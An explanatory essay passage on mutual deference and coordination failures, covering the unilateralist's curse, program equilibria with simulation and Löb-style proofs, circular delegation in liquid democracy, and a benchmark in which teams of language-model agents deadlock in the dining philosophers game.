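Alternatively, the agents can keep their own opinions but follow a norm about who acts, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they predict that a majority would vote in favour. Even an arbitrary norm such as "the tallest decides" would remove the bias towards action, though the decision would then depend on one person's judgment. Alice and Bob would agree on who decides, so they couldn't end up deferring to each other.

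Every remedy that reduces harmful action also makes the agents miss more good projects. The table applies the same model to Alice and Bob.

| Rule | Act when the value is −1 | Fail to act when the value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Either may act on an estimate above 0 | 29% | 3% |
| Either may act on an estimate above 0.54 | 12% | 10% |
| Either may act on an estimate above 1 | 5% | 25% |
| The taller decides, on an estimate above 0 | 16% | 16% |
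| Both must have estimates above 0 | 3% | 29% |

The bottom row shows the reverse of the curse. When any one agent can block a project, the most pessimistic agent decides the outcome, and too little gets done. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of United Nations Security Council vetoes, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

The 0.54 threshold can itself produce mutual deference. If Alice and Bob both have estimates of 0.5, each leaves it to the other to act. Yet their estimates together imply that the project is worth about 0.33 on average, so they should go ahead. The threshold is the best they can do without talking, but they could correct the mistake by telling each other their estimates once.

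The principle of conformity also faces a historical objection. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only because it offset too much respect for authority. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their admission about mavericks and argues that acting alone is usually beneficial.

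Neither side has a count of cases that would settle this. But Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle makes matters worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act alone. If Alice and Bob both tend to defer, they would do better to choose one of them to decide than to raise their thresholds for acting alone.

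## Rules that depend on what the other agent will do

Instead of choosing a decider in advance, Alice and Bob could each make their choice depend on the other's. For example, Alice might resolve to name a site only if Bob won't. Her rule works if Bob has already made up his mind, but it causes problems if his choice also depends on hers.

### Consistent outcomes

A rule like Alice's is a function from the other agent's move to her own. If her rule is f and Bob's is g, then her move a and his move b both follow their rules only if a = f(b) and b = g(a). Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = f(g(a)), so a must be a fixed point of the combined rule, a move that the rule turns back into itself.

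Two simple rules show what can happen. A copier makes the same move as the other agent, and an opposer makes the opposite move.

| Alice | Bob | Outcomes that fit both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Copies | Both act, or both wait |
| Opposes | Opposes | Only Alice acts, or only Bob acts |
| Copies | Opposes | None |

Copying might suit the job that needs two signatures, since each agent in effect promises to sign if the other does. But their rules are also satisfied if neither signs. Opposing suits the act-or-defer game, where exactly one agent should act. It doesn't matter which one does, but the rules give Alice and Bob no way to choose. If Alice copies and Bob opposes, no outcome satisfies both rules. If she acts, he should wait, so she should wait, so he should act, and so on.

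Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, call an outcome coherent if every agent's move is justified by that agent's own rule. They show that a set of rules can have no coherent outcome, exactly one, or several. A single agent can prevent any outcome from being coherent with a rule such as "I'll cooperate if and only if I won't". In a committee where each member votes yes if and only if everyone else does, the coherent outcomes are a unanimous yes and a unanimous no. Mixing rules can add others, such as a 3–2 vote in a committee of five where three members vote yes when a majority does and the other two vote yes only when everybody does.

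Coherence does not depend on payoffs, so a stall can be coherent. Checking whether a proposed outcome is coherent is quick, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

They also show that there is exactly one coherent outcome if the dependencies between decisions never form a loop. You can then work out the decisions in order, starting with those that don't depend on any others. For Alice and Bob, this means at least one must choose without regard to what the other is about to do.

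### Simulating each other

Suppose Alice and Bob each leave the choice to a computer program that can read the other program's code. Game theorists call this a program game. They have mostly studied it with the prisoner's dilemma, where it allows cooperation that would otherwise be irrational. The simplest successful program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. This is fragile, because two such programs that differ only in spacing will defect against each other.

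Looking at what the other program does seems better, but if Alice's and Bob's programs each do this by running the other, neither ever halts. Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, which runs Bob's again, and each copy waits for a result from the next. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes this as an infinite regress.

Two copiers have two consistent outcomes, but their programs never reach either one because each simulates the other. This problem is different from having no consistent outcome. The regress doesn't occur if only one program simulates the other.

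The game also needs a rule for what move a program has made if it never halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows for treating such a program as having made a default move, such as defecting. The driller in effect does the same by treating silence at the deadline as leaving the choice to the other person. Under his rule, if both programs are still running at the deadline, Alice and Bob have deferred to each other.

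### Grounded simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple solution. With some small probability e, a program makes a fixed move without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and responds to the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fixed move is to cooperate and the response is to copy the simulated move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

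If both programs work this way, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them makes its fixed move. Let L be the average number of programs in the chain, including the first. The first program always runs, and with probability 1 − e it starts another chain just like its own. So

L = 1 + (1 − e)L, which gives L = 1/e

With e = 0.1, a chain contains ten programs on average. The chance that it contains more than k programs is (1 − e)ᵏ, which falls below 1% at k = 44. A smaller e makes the programs more responsive to each other but also slower. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) called this a little wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could skip the simulations by drawing the chain's length at random and computing the result directly.

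These programs halt, but they may not make a useful decision. If Alice and Bob both copy and their fixed move is "wait", the last program in the chain waits, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Neither agent then names a site. If the fixed move is "act", both always act and they clash.

Opposers do better. Suppose their fixed move is "act", and let p be the probability that each one acts. A program acts if it makes its fixed move, or if it runs a simulation in which the other program waits:

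p = e + (1 − e)(1 − p), which gives p = 1/(2 − e)

With e = 0.1, p is about 0.526. If Alice's and Bob's programs use independent random numbers, the chance that exactly one acts is 2p(1 − p), or 49.9%. They both wait 22.4% of the time and both act 27.7% of the time. The table compares this with other pairs of programs at the same e.

| Rules | Fixed moves | Exactly one acts | Both wait | Both act |
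|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy | Both "wait" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both copy | Both "act" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both oppose | Both "act" | 49.9% | 22.4% | 27.7% |
| Both oppose | Both "wait" | 49.9% | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| Alice copies, Bob opposes | Both "act" | 50.0% | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Both oppose | Alice "act", Bob "wait" | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two opposers with the same fixed move do no better by simulating each other than they could by each flipping a biased coin. Each simulation reverses the move that comes back, so whether a program acts depends only on whether the number of simulations is even or odd, and that number is random. In the act-or-defer game, two identical agents do best if each acts with probability 1/(1 + c), where c is the loss from a clash. Opposers match this exactly if e = 1 − c. When a clash is as bad as having no well, e would have to be zero and the programs would never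 halt, but a small positive e gets close to the best probability.

Simulation is more useful when the partner may be using a different rule. If Bob always waits, an opposer with the fixed move "act" always acts. If Bob always acts, the opposer waits 90% of the time. If the agent flipped a fair coin instead, exactly one of the two would act only half the time in either case.

The last row of the table shows how to avoid failure altogether. If Alice's program simulates Bob's and gets his fixed move, "wait", it acts, which is also its own fixed move. If Bob's program gets "act" from simulating Alice's, it waits, which is his fixed move. So Alice acts and Bob waits however long the chain is. In general, if the two fixed moves together are a consistent outcome of the rules, the programs always produce that outcome.

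This requires Alice and Bob to agree beforehand on who has which fixed move, and that agreement alone settles who decides. The simulation helps if they get confused and both take the waiting role. Opposers then stall 27.7% of the time, while programs that simply carried out their fixed moves would stall every time.

### Shared random numbers and a third agent

Oesterheld's method can break down when a third agent joins. Suppose Carol has a program too, and each program makes its fixed move with probability e and otherwise simulates both of the others. At e = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so simulations tend to multiply faster than they end. A program halts if it makes its fixed move or if both of its simulations halt, so its chance of halting, h, satisfies h = e + (1 − e)h². When e is below 1/2, h is the smaller solution, e/(1 − e). At e = 0.1 that is 1/9, so eight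 out of nine runs never end.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a solution to this problem. In one version, all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below e and treats the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position zero, it makes an opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the programs at earlier positions by giving them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Each simulation is therefore closer to position zero, so the whole process halts with probability 1 for any number of players. The programs can also respond to the whole history of moves instead of only the last one.

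Shared random numbers can hurt agents who need to make different moves. If Alice and Bob are opposers with the opening move "act", both act at position zero. At position one, each sees the other act, so both wait. At position two, both act again. They always make the same move, so it never happens that only one of them acts, and with e = 0.1 they stall 47.4% of the time. To benefit from the shared numbers, they need a rule that treats them differently, such as "Alice acts if the next number is below 1/2, and otherwise Bob does".

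*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes another way to start the process, by choosing at random which player goes first and giving that player an empty prediction. If Alice and Bob could both see that choice, and each acted when given an empty prediction and otherwise did the opposite of what the other was predicted to do, the first would act and the second would wait. The decider would therefore be chosen at random.

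### Proving instead of simulating

A program can also try to prove what the other program will do. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about programs.

Suppose Alice and Bob use this rule for the job that needs two signatures, so each program signs if it can prove that the other will sign. Both programs sign, even though there seems to be another regress, in which a proof about Bob's program requires a proof about Alice's, which requires a proof about Bob's. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. By this theorem, if the axioms prove □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof", they also prove P. This is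 surprising because □P → P looks trivial, but the axioms can't prove it for every P, since they can't prove in general that whatever they prove is true.

Let A be "Alice's program signs" and B be "Bob's program signs". The argument then goes as follows:

1. From the code, □A → B and □B → A. If there is a proof that one program signs, the other will find it and sign.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both programs sign: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
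3. A proof that both sign contains a proof about each of them: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining these gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove A ∧ B. Each program can therefore find the proof it needs, and both sign.

Both programs refusing to sign also looks consistent, as it does for two copiers. Barasz and colleagues explain that both sign instead because each program signs if it finds a proof and refuses if it doesn't. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy.

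James Payor found a related result with a shorter proof. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it for a group, where x stands for "everyone cooperates". It calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. Suppose the members cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy, so that □(□x → x) → x. Then everyone cooperates:

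1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, because an implication holds whenever its conclusion does.
2. So if x has a proof, □x → x has one too: □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □x → x, so the group is trustworthy.
5. Step 4 is itself a proof, so the group can verify that it is trustworthy: □(□x → x).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give x.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to groups of agents with different proof systems and estimates that the resulting proofs are about three times more efficient than proofs that use Löb's theorem.

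### What the proofs assume

Each program must be able to read the code the other actually runs, but the two programs don't have to look alike. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different axioms, as long as their axioms share a core strong enough for the argument.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that the method still works if the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length. Barasz and colleagues note that this limit must be large enough. If it is too small, neither program finds a proof, so neither signs.

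It may also be impossible to prove much about the other program. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, whose behaviour is hard to derive from its code. They prefer simulation partly because a program can run such a network without understanding it. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* adds that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to uncertain beliefs. Someone can think their belief about x is very probably accurate while also thinking x unlikely. The essay regards Payor's lemma as more promising for such beliefs.

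The two approaches work together. Oesterheld shows that a FairBot and a grounded copier whose fixed move is to cooperate will cooperate with each other. The copier either makes its fixed move or copies the FairBot, so it cooperates if the FairBot does. The FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the copier cooperates. These two facts together satisfy the condition for Löb's theorem.

### Using proofs to choose a decider

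Cooperation requires both programs to make the same move, but as Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, the argument doesn't depend on that move being a good one. If each program waits when it can prove that the other waits, and otherwise acts, the same five steps prove that both wait, so Alice and Bob would be guaranteed to defer to each other.

Choosing a decider requires one program to act and the other to wait, so it seems natural for each to act if it can prove that the other will wait. The table shows what happens under this rule and three others when both programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic.

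| Rule that both programs follow | Result |
|---|---|
| Act if you can prove the other acts, otherwise wait | Both act |
| Wait if you can prove the other waits, otherwise act | Both wait |
| Act if you can prove the other waits, otherwise wait | Both wait |
| Wait if you can prove the other acts, otherwise act | Both act |

The first two rows follow from Löb's theorem. In the last two, neither program finds a proof, so both fall back on their default. In the third row, for example, Alice's program needs a proof that Bob's waits, and Bob's waits only if there is no proof that Alice's waits. A proof that Bob's waits would therefore show that some statement has no proof. Since inconsistent axioms can prove anything, that would also show that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so Alice's program never finds its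 proof, and neither does Bob's.

The tie breaks if Alice's program reasons from stronger axioms, for example by also assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It can then follow the argument in the last paragraph and conclude that Bob's search will fail and he will wait, so it acts. Bob's program still finds no proof, so it waits. A longer search limit can have a similar effect if it lets Alice's program check every step of Bob's search and confirm that it fails.

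A plan that names the decider also works. Suppose the plan is "Alice acts and Bob waits", and each program does its part if it can prove that the other will do its part. With A as "Alice acts" and B as "Bob waits", the same five steps show that both programs carry out the plan. Two agents can therefore use Löb's theorem to follow a division of roles, but both need to start with the same division. If each program's plan makes its own side the decider, and each waits when it can't prove that the other will do its part, both wait, as in the third row of the table.

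Programs that can read each other's code have an easier way to agree on roles. Alice and Bob could both use the rule "act if your program's text comes first in alphabetical order, and otherwise wait". Even a stray space, which stops two programs from recognising each other as copies, would be enough to decide which of them acts. If the texts are identical, the programs still need names or a coin flip to assign the roles.

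## Circular delegation in larger groups

Suppose Alice and Bob's charity has grown to hundreds of members, who vote on where to put each new well. Many have no time to read the surveys, so each member can either vote or pass their vote to another member, who can pass it on again. This system is called liquid democracy. Christoff and Grossi (2018) note in *Liquid Democracy* that Germany's Pirate Party and Demoex, a local party in Sweden, have used it to coordinate their representatives.

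In a large group, circular delegation doesn't necessarily prevent a decision, because people outside the circle may still vote. But it can waste votes, and if nobody votes, the group stalls.

### Where the votes go

A delegation graph has a dot for each member and an arrow from each delegating member to the person they chose. A member who votes directly has an arrow pointing back to themselves. Since everyone has exactly one outgoing arrow, following the arrows from any member leads either to a voter or into a cycle of delegating members.

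Seven people are voting on where to put a well. Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Alice. Dan delegates to Alice, and Erin to Dan. Grace delegates to Frank, who votes for the north site. The well goes north on Frank's two votes, and the other five votes are not counted. Three of those belong to the people in the cycle, and two belong to Dan and Erin, who may not know that there is a cycle.

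### The chance that nobody votes

Christoff and Grossi calculate how often a group would lose every vote if its members chose at random. Suppose each of n members is equally likely to vote north, vote south, or delegate to any one of the other n − 1 members. Of these n + 1 options, n − 1 are delegations, so the chance that nobody votes is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))ⁿ = (1 − 2/(n + 1))ⁿ

This is 0.111 for two members, 0.125 for three and 0.134 for ten. As the group grows, it tends to 1/e², or about 0.135.

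With three members there are 4³ = 64 combinations of choices, and all three delegate in eight of them. In two of the eight, the delegations form a circle of three. In the other six, two members delegate to each other and the third delegates to one of them. In six more combinations, two members delegate to each other while the third votes. So the group loses at least two votes in 14 of the 64 combinations, or 22%.

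Larger groups are no less likely to end up with nobody voting, because each member has more people to delegate to. In a group of n, an average of 2n/(n + 1) members vote, which is always less than two. If members could only vote north, vote south or abstain, with equal probability, the chance that nobody votes would be (1/3)ⁿ, which soon becomes negligible as the group grows.

Christoff and Grossi warn that their figure isn't a realistic estimate, and suggest using election data to find out whether large parts of an electorate ever lose their votes to cycles. The result depends heavily on how people choose. If each member instead votes with probability 1/2 and otherwise delegates to someone at random, the chance that a given vote ends up in a cycle is roughly 1/(n − 1) in a large group of n members. With 101 members, that is about 1%.

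### Choosing a delegate for a reason

Real voters don't pick delegates at random. In *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018) model voters who want their own votes to be accurate. Each voter has a *type*, which is whichever of two options is better for her. Types can differ between voters, and voters are unsure of their own. If voter i votes herself, she chooses the option that is better for her with probability qᵢ, which is at least 1/2. The effort of voting lowers her utility by eᵢ, so her utility from voting is qᵢ − eᵢ. Bloembergen and colleagues assume this is at least 1/2, the utility of a random choice.

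If she delegates and her vote ends up with voter j, her utility is

qⱼpᵢⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)(1 − pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that i and j have the same type. The first term covers the case where j has the same type and votes correctly. The second covers the case where j has the opposite type and votes for the wrong option, which happens to be the right one for i. If her vote ends up in a cycle, her utility is 1/2.

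Suppose Alice and Bob have the same type, each with an accuracy of 0.8 and an effort of 0.1. The table lists Alice's utility first.

| | Bob votes | Bob delegates to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice votes | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Alice delegates to Bob | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This resembles the act-or-defer game, except that each voter would prefer the other to make the effort, so they don't share the same payoffs. Even if effort is left out, the model measures how well a voter's own vote serves her rather than whether the group makes the right choice.

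Anyone in a cycle gets a payoff of 1/2, and could get more by voting if qᵢ − eᵢ is above 1/2. If that holds for everyone, no equilibrium contains a cycle. Showing that an equilibrium exists is harder. Bloembergen and colleagues prove that one does if voting takes no effort, the voters' types are independent, and everyone's accuracy is at least 1/2. Their proof starts with everyone voting, then lets voters switch to their best replies one at a time, in any order.

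In a common-payoff game, one-at-a-time replies must eventually end because each one raises the shared payoff. Here the voters have separate utilities, so the proof must show that one voter's gain never hurts another.

This is easiest to see if everyone has the same type. A delegator's utility is then just the accuracy of whoever finally casts her vote. If Alice switches to a delegate whose chain ends with a more accurate voter, every vote that passes through Alice also goes to that voter. The people who delegated those votes gain as much as she does, because they share her final voter both before and after the switch. Everybody else is unaffected. She never joins a cycle, because her utility is already at least 1/2. Each switch raises somebody's utility and lowers nobody's, so the group never returns to an earlier arrangement, and the switching must stop.

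If the types may differ, let aᵢ be twice the probability that the north is better for voter i, minus one. It is positive if i leans north and negative if she leans south. Let bⱼ = 2qⱼ − 1. Because the types are independent, the utility of a delegator whose vote ends up with j simplifies to

½(1 + aᵢaⱼbⱼ)

People who lean the same way therefore rank the final voters in the same order. Nobody in the process delegates for a utility below 1/2, so everyone whose vote passes through Alice leans the same way as she does, and a switch that is good for her is also good for them.

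Each assumption matters. Suppose voting takes effort, and Alice has an accuracy of 0.9 and an effort of 0.2. Her utility from voting is 0.7, while Carol, who has the same type and delegates to her, gets 0.9. If Bob, who also has the same type, is voting with an accuracy of 0.75, Alice does better by delegating to him, and Carol's utility falls to 0.75. Bloembergen and colleagues prove by a different method that an equilibrium still exists when effort matters, provided the types are fixed rather than random, but they leave the general case open.

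Independence can fail too. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same type 55% of the time, as do Bob and Carol, but Alice and Carol have the same type only 10% of the time. Alice's accuracy is 0.5001, Bob's is 0.51 and Carol's is 0.61. Bob gains slightly by delegating to Carol, and Alice would gain slightly by delegating to Bob if he voted himself. But if both delegate, Carol casts Alice's vote, and Alice's accuracy drops to 0.412.

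Bloembergen and colleagues also simulated networks of 250 voters who all had the same type and could delegate only to their neighbours. Average accuracy was about 0.75, and average effort, in the simulations that included it, was 0.025. When voters revised their choices one at a time, the process always settled with every vote cast by one person, who was the most accurate voter or very close to it. When all voters chose at once, knowing only their neighbours' accuracy, up to half ended up in delegation cycles in the simulations that included effort.

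Even a small effort of voting can cause circular delegation, because it makes people willing to delegate to someone slightly less accurate than themselves. Without effort, each person delegates only to a more accurate neighbour, so accuracy rises along every chain and no chain can return to its start. But if Alice has an accuracy of 0.80 and an effort of 0.025, she gets 0.775 by voting and would rather delegate to Bob, whose accuracy is 0.79. Bob would also rather delegate to her, so they form a cycle if they choose at the same moment.

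### Delegations that apply only when someone is absent

So far, each member has had to choose between voting and delegating. In practice, people often delegate long before they know whether they will vote on a particular question. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) studies *default delegations*, which apply only if the person who made them doesn't vote, so Alice can name Bob as her delegate and still vote herself.

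With default delegations, Alice and Bob can name each other without harm. If only one of them votes, that person casts both votes. If both vote, the delegations have no effect. If neither votes, both votes are lost, as they would have been without the delegations.

In Brill and colleagues' model, each voter has a position on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent political opinion, and votes with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Each also has a *tolerance*, the greatest distance at which they would accept a representative. A voter's utility is their tolerance minus the distance to whoever finally casts their vote, or zero if nobody does.

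They prove that cycles are a normal part of equilibrium under three conditions:

- Acceptance is mutual, so Alice would accept Bob as a representative exactly when he would accept her.
- Everyone's probability of voting is strictly between 0 and 1.
- There are no exact ties, meaning that no two voters share a position and nobody is exactly at the limit of someone else's tolerance.

In every equilibrium, each connected group of two or more voters then contains exactly one cycle. To see why, suppose Bob has named Alice but she has named nobody. Bob must find her acceptable, so she finds him acceptable too. If she names him back, nothing changes when she votes. When she doesn't vote and he does, he casts her vote, which she prefers to losing it. Naming him therefore raises her expected utility by

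(1 − p_A)p_B(τ_A − distance)

where p_A and p_B are their probabilities of voting and τ_A is her tolerance. This is positive, so it can't be an equilibrium for her to name nobody. A connected group can't contain two cycles, because each person names only one delegate.

The number of lost votes depends on the arrangement. A cycle loses votes only if everyone in it fails to vote. If it has k members, the expected loss is

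(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ) × (k + expected votes passed in from outside)

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each vote with probability 0.3.

| Default delegations | Expected votes lost, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.10 |
| Alice and Bob name each other | 1.68 |
| Alice names Bob, and Bob names Carol | 1.53 |
| Alice names Bob, Bob names Carol, and Carol names Alice | 1.03 |

If people who delegated could not vote themselves, the same cycle would have lost all three votes. The cycle helps only if people are absent at different times. If all three are absent together 70% of the time and present together otherwise, the cycle loses 2.1 votes on average, the same as without delegation.

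The delegations don't change the chance that nobody votes, which is 0.7³, or 34%, in every row. They only let people who vote also cast votes for those who don't.

Brill and colleagues also ran simulations with random positions, tolerances and probabilities of voting. In equilibrium, groups of 20 cast 95% of their votes on average. When the researchers broke each cycle at a random point, so that one member no longer had a delegate, the average fell to 86%. Without delegation, it was 50%.

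Equilibria don't always exist in this model, even with only three voters. But when all voters had the same tolerance, a search in which they responded one at a time found an equilibrium in all 20,000 random cases.

These voters don't have common payoffs, because each wants a representative close to their own position. A cycle that helps one voter can therefore hurt another. In one of Brill and colleagues' examples, Alice is at 0.12, Bob at 0.5 and Carol at 0.88, and each tolerates a distance of up to 0.4. Bob votes 90% of the time, and Alice and Carol each vote 10% of the time. Their total utility is highest if Alice and Carol name Bob and he names nobody. But Bob can gain 0.0002 by naming Alice, which creates a cycle between them. Carol then loses about 0.003, because her vote may end up with Alice, who is far beyond the distance Carol tolerates.

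If they cared only about losing as few votes as possible, this conflict would disappear. Brill and colleagues point out that a single cycle through everyone would then be the best arrangement.

### Voters who want the same answer

More votes don't always lead to a better decision. In *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) study voters who receive private evidence about which of two options is correct. Some groups include partisans, who want one option regardless of the evidence. In other groups, everybody wants the correct option and so has the same payoff. All the voters choose at the same time whether to vote, abstain or delegate, and votes caught in a delegation cycle count as abstentions.

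When everyone has the same payoff, the best possible arrangement is an equilibrium. Since delegation is optional, this arrangement is at least as good as the best one under ordinary voting, but finding it can be difficult. Suppose a group has one expert, whose evidence points to the correct option 70% of the time, and eight other voters, whose evidence does so 60% of the time. According to a 1982 result by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, the ideal weight for a voter with accuracy q is proportional to log(q/(1 − q)). The expert should therefore have about 2.1 times the weight of each of the others, so one person should delegate to the expert and everyone else should vote.

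The table gives the chance that the group chooses correctly under different arrangements.

| Delegations | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|
| Nobody delegates | 75.7% |
| One person delegates to the expert | 75.9% |
| Two delegate to the expert, and three to other non-experts | 72.0% |
| Everyone delegates to the expert | 70.0% |

In this example, the best amount of delegation gains 0.2 percentage points, while too much can lose nearly six. The group can also get stuck, because nobody can improve on either of the last two arrangements by changing only their own choice. In the third, the expert holds three votes and three other people hold two each, which balances these four people's evidence well but ignores that of the other five.

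A cycle of all nine voters would be less stable. With no votes cast, the group would choose at random and be right half the time. If one non-expert voted instead of delegating, that person would cast all nine votes and be right 60% of the time.

Smaller cycles can last, sometimes harmlessly. Suppose Alice and Bob are each right 55% of the time and delegate to each other, while Carol is right 80% of the time and votes. If Alice voted, she would also cast Bob's vote and outvote Carol, so the group would be right only 55% of the time. Alice does better by staying in the cycle, which in effect lets her and Bob abstain. She could get the same result by delegating to Carol.

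In experiments published in 2022 by Campbell, Casella and co-authors, people systematically delegated more than was useful and did worse than they would have under simple majority voting, according to Dhillon and colleagues. Dhillon and colleagues also mention that a few celebrities collected large numbers of votes when the German Pirate Party tried liquid democracy. This evidence suggests that people defer too readily, but it doesn't show how often they form cycles, since too much delegation can also concentrate votes among a few delegates.

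Taking turns to delegate helps in theory. Dhillon and colleagues describe a model by Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson in which voters share an objective and can see all the delegations made so far. They keep delegating until no further delegation would make the group more accurate, and the result is never less accurate than if nobody had delegated. But when Armstrong and Larson tested delegation with machine-learning classifiers as the voters, it didn't significantly improve accuracy.

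### Ways to deal with cycles

One remedy is to let people rank several delegates, so that a vote stuck in a cycle can go to someone's second choice. This doesn't help if the people in the cycle have ranked only each other. Even if their second choices are outside the cycle, the group needs a rule for whose to use. Suppose Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Alice, and that Alice's second choice is Dan and Bob's is Erin. If Alice's vote goes to Dan, he gets all three votes, because Bob's and Carol's still pass to Alice. Erin would get all three if Bob's second choice were used instead. If Dan and Erin disagree, the rule may decide the outcome.

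Another remedy, which Brill and colleagues attribute to Kahng and co-authors, is to let people delegate only to someone more competent than themselves. This prevents cycles if everyone uses the same ranking of competence, but not if each person judges competence for themselves. The rule can also give a few people so many votes that the group does worse than under ordinary voting. The most competent person has nobody to delegate to, so if they don't vote, any votes delegated to them are lost.

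LiquidFeedback, the software that the Pirate Party used, allows cycles but suspends a person's delegation whenever that person votes. Its developers call circular delegation "a nonexistent problem" (quoted in Christoff and Grossi). If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Chris and Chris to Alice, and only Alice votes, she casts all three votes. If Alice and Chris both vote, Alice casts only her own, and Chris casts his own and Bob's. Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, note that people sometimes create short cycles on purpose in case they forget to vote, and conclude that "cycles are beneficial at most". Nitsche co-wrote the book on LiquidFeedback, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it follows if delegating doesn't affect whether people vote.

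Suspension can also prevent votes from becoming too concentrated. Suppose everyone votes half the time, and 10,000 people delegate along a single line that ends with Alice. When Alice votes, she casts fewer than two votes on average, as Grossi and Nitsche show, because votes from further back usually reach someone else who is voting before they reach her. But if all 10,000 delegate directly to her, she casts about 5,001.

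The case for keeping cycles is weaker if having a delegate makes people less likely to vote. Brill and colleagues assume fixed probabilities of voting, and suggest that future work let voters choose them. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol would each vote 30% of the time without delegates, but only 10% of the time in a cycle, because each relies on the other two. The cycle loses 2.19 votes on average, slightly more than the 2.10 lost without delegating. The chance that nobody votes rises from 34% to 73%. Suspending delegations can't prevent this, because it takes effect only once somebody votes.

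## What happens in teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents are a more practical test than the cases so far, which have mostly involved ideal reasoners or people. Many teams consist of copies of one language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, working towards one goal. The agents therefore share an objective, and their similarity makes ties hard to break.

Researchers don't seem to have tested mutual deference directly by giving two AI agents with a shared objective a decision that each can hand to the other. The closest experiments make agents wait for shared resources. Others look at agents that leave a problem for someone else to fix, and older reports describe agents that exchange courtesies without deciding anything.

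### Waiting for a fork

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has language models play the dining philosophers, with forks instead of chopsticks. A separate copy of a model controls each philosopher. At each step, a philosopher can pick up the fork on its left or right, put down whatever it holds, or wait. A philosopher who gets both forks eats and then returns them. Each copy sees only its own philosopher's state and the two nearest forks. Every copy has instructions to avoid deadlock, get the group as many meals as possible and share them fairly, so the philosophers have a common objective.

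The table shows how often groups of five deadlocked, over 20 or 30 games for each entry.

| Model | All choose at once | At once, with one message per step | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 90% | 87% | 0% |
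| Random moves | 13% | – | 0% |

In one game, three copies of GPT-5.2 chose at the same time while all the forks were free. Each decided to follow a consistent order by taking its right fork first, so each ended up holding one fork and needing a neighbour's. A consistent order prevents deadlock if it is the same for everyone, for example if the forks are numbered and everyone takes the lower-numbered one first. But "right fork first" sends each philosopher to a different fork, just as "you decide" points Alice and Bob to different people. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of games with three philosophers choosing at the same time.

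Philosophers who moved at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, though the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. This is what we would expect from the theory of identical agents.

These deadlocks are not quite mutual deference, because the philosophers all act first and only then start to wait for each other. Under the benchmark's original rules, a game ended as soon as every philosopher held exactly one fork, so nobody had a chance to put one down. The rates for simultaneous choice therefore measure how often the philosophers got into a deadlock, but not whether they could have got out of it.

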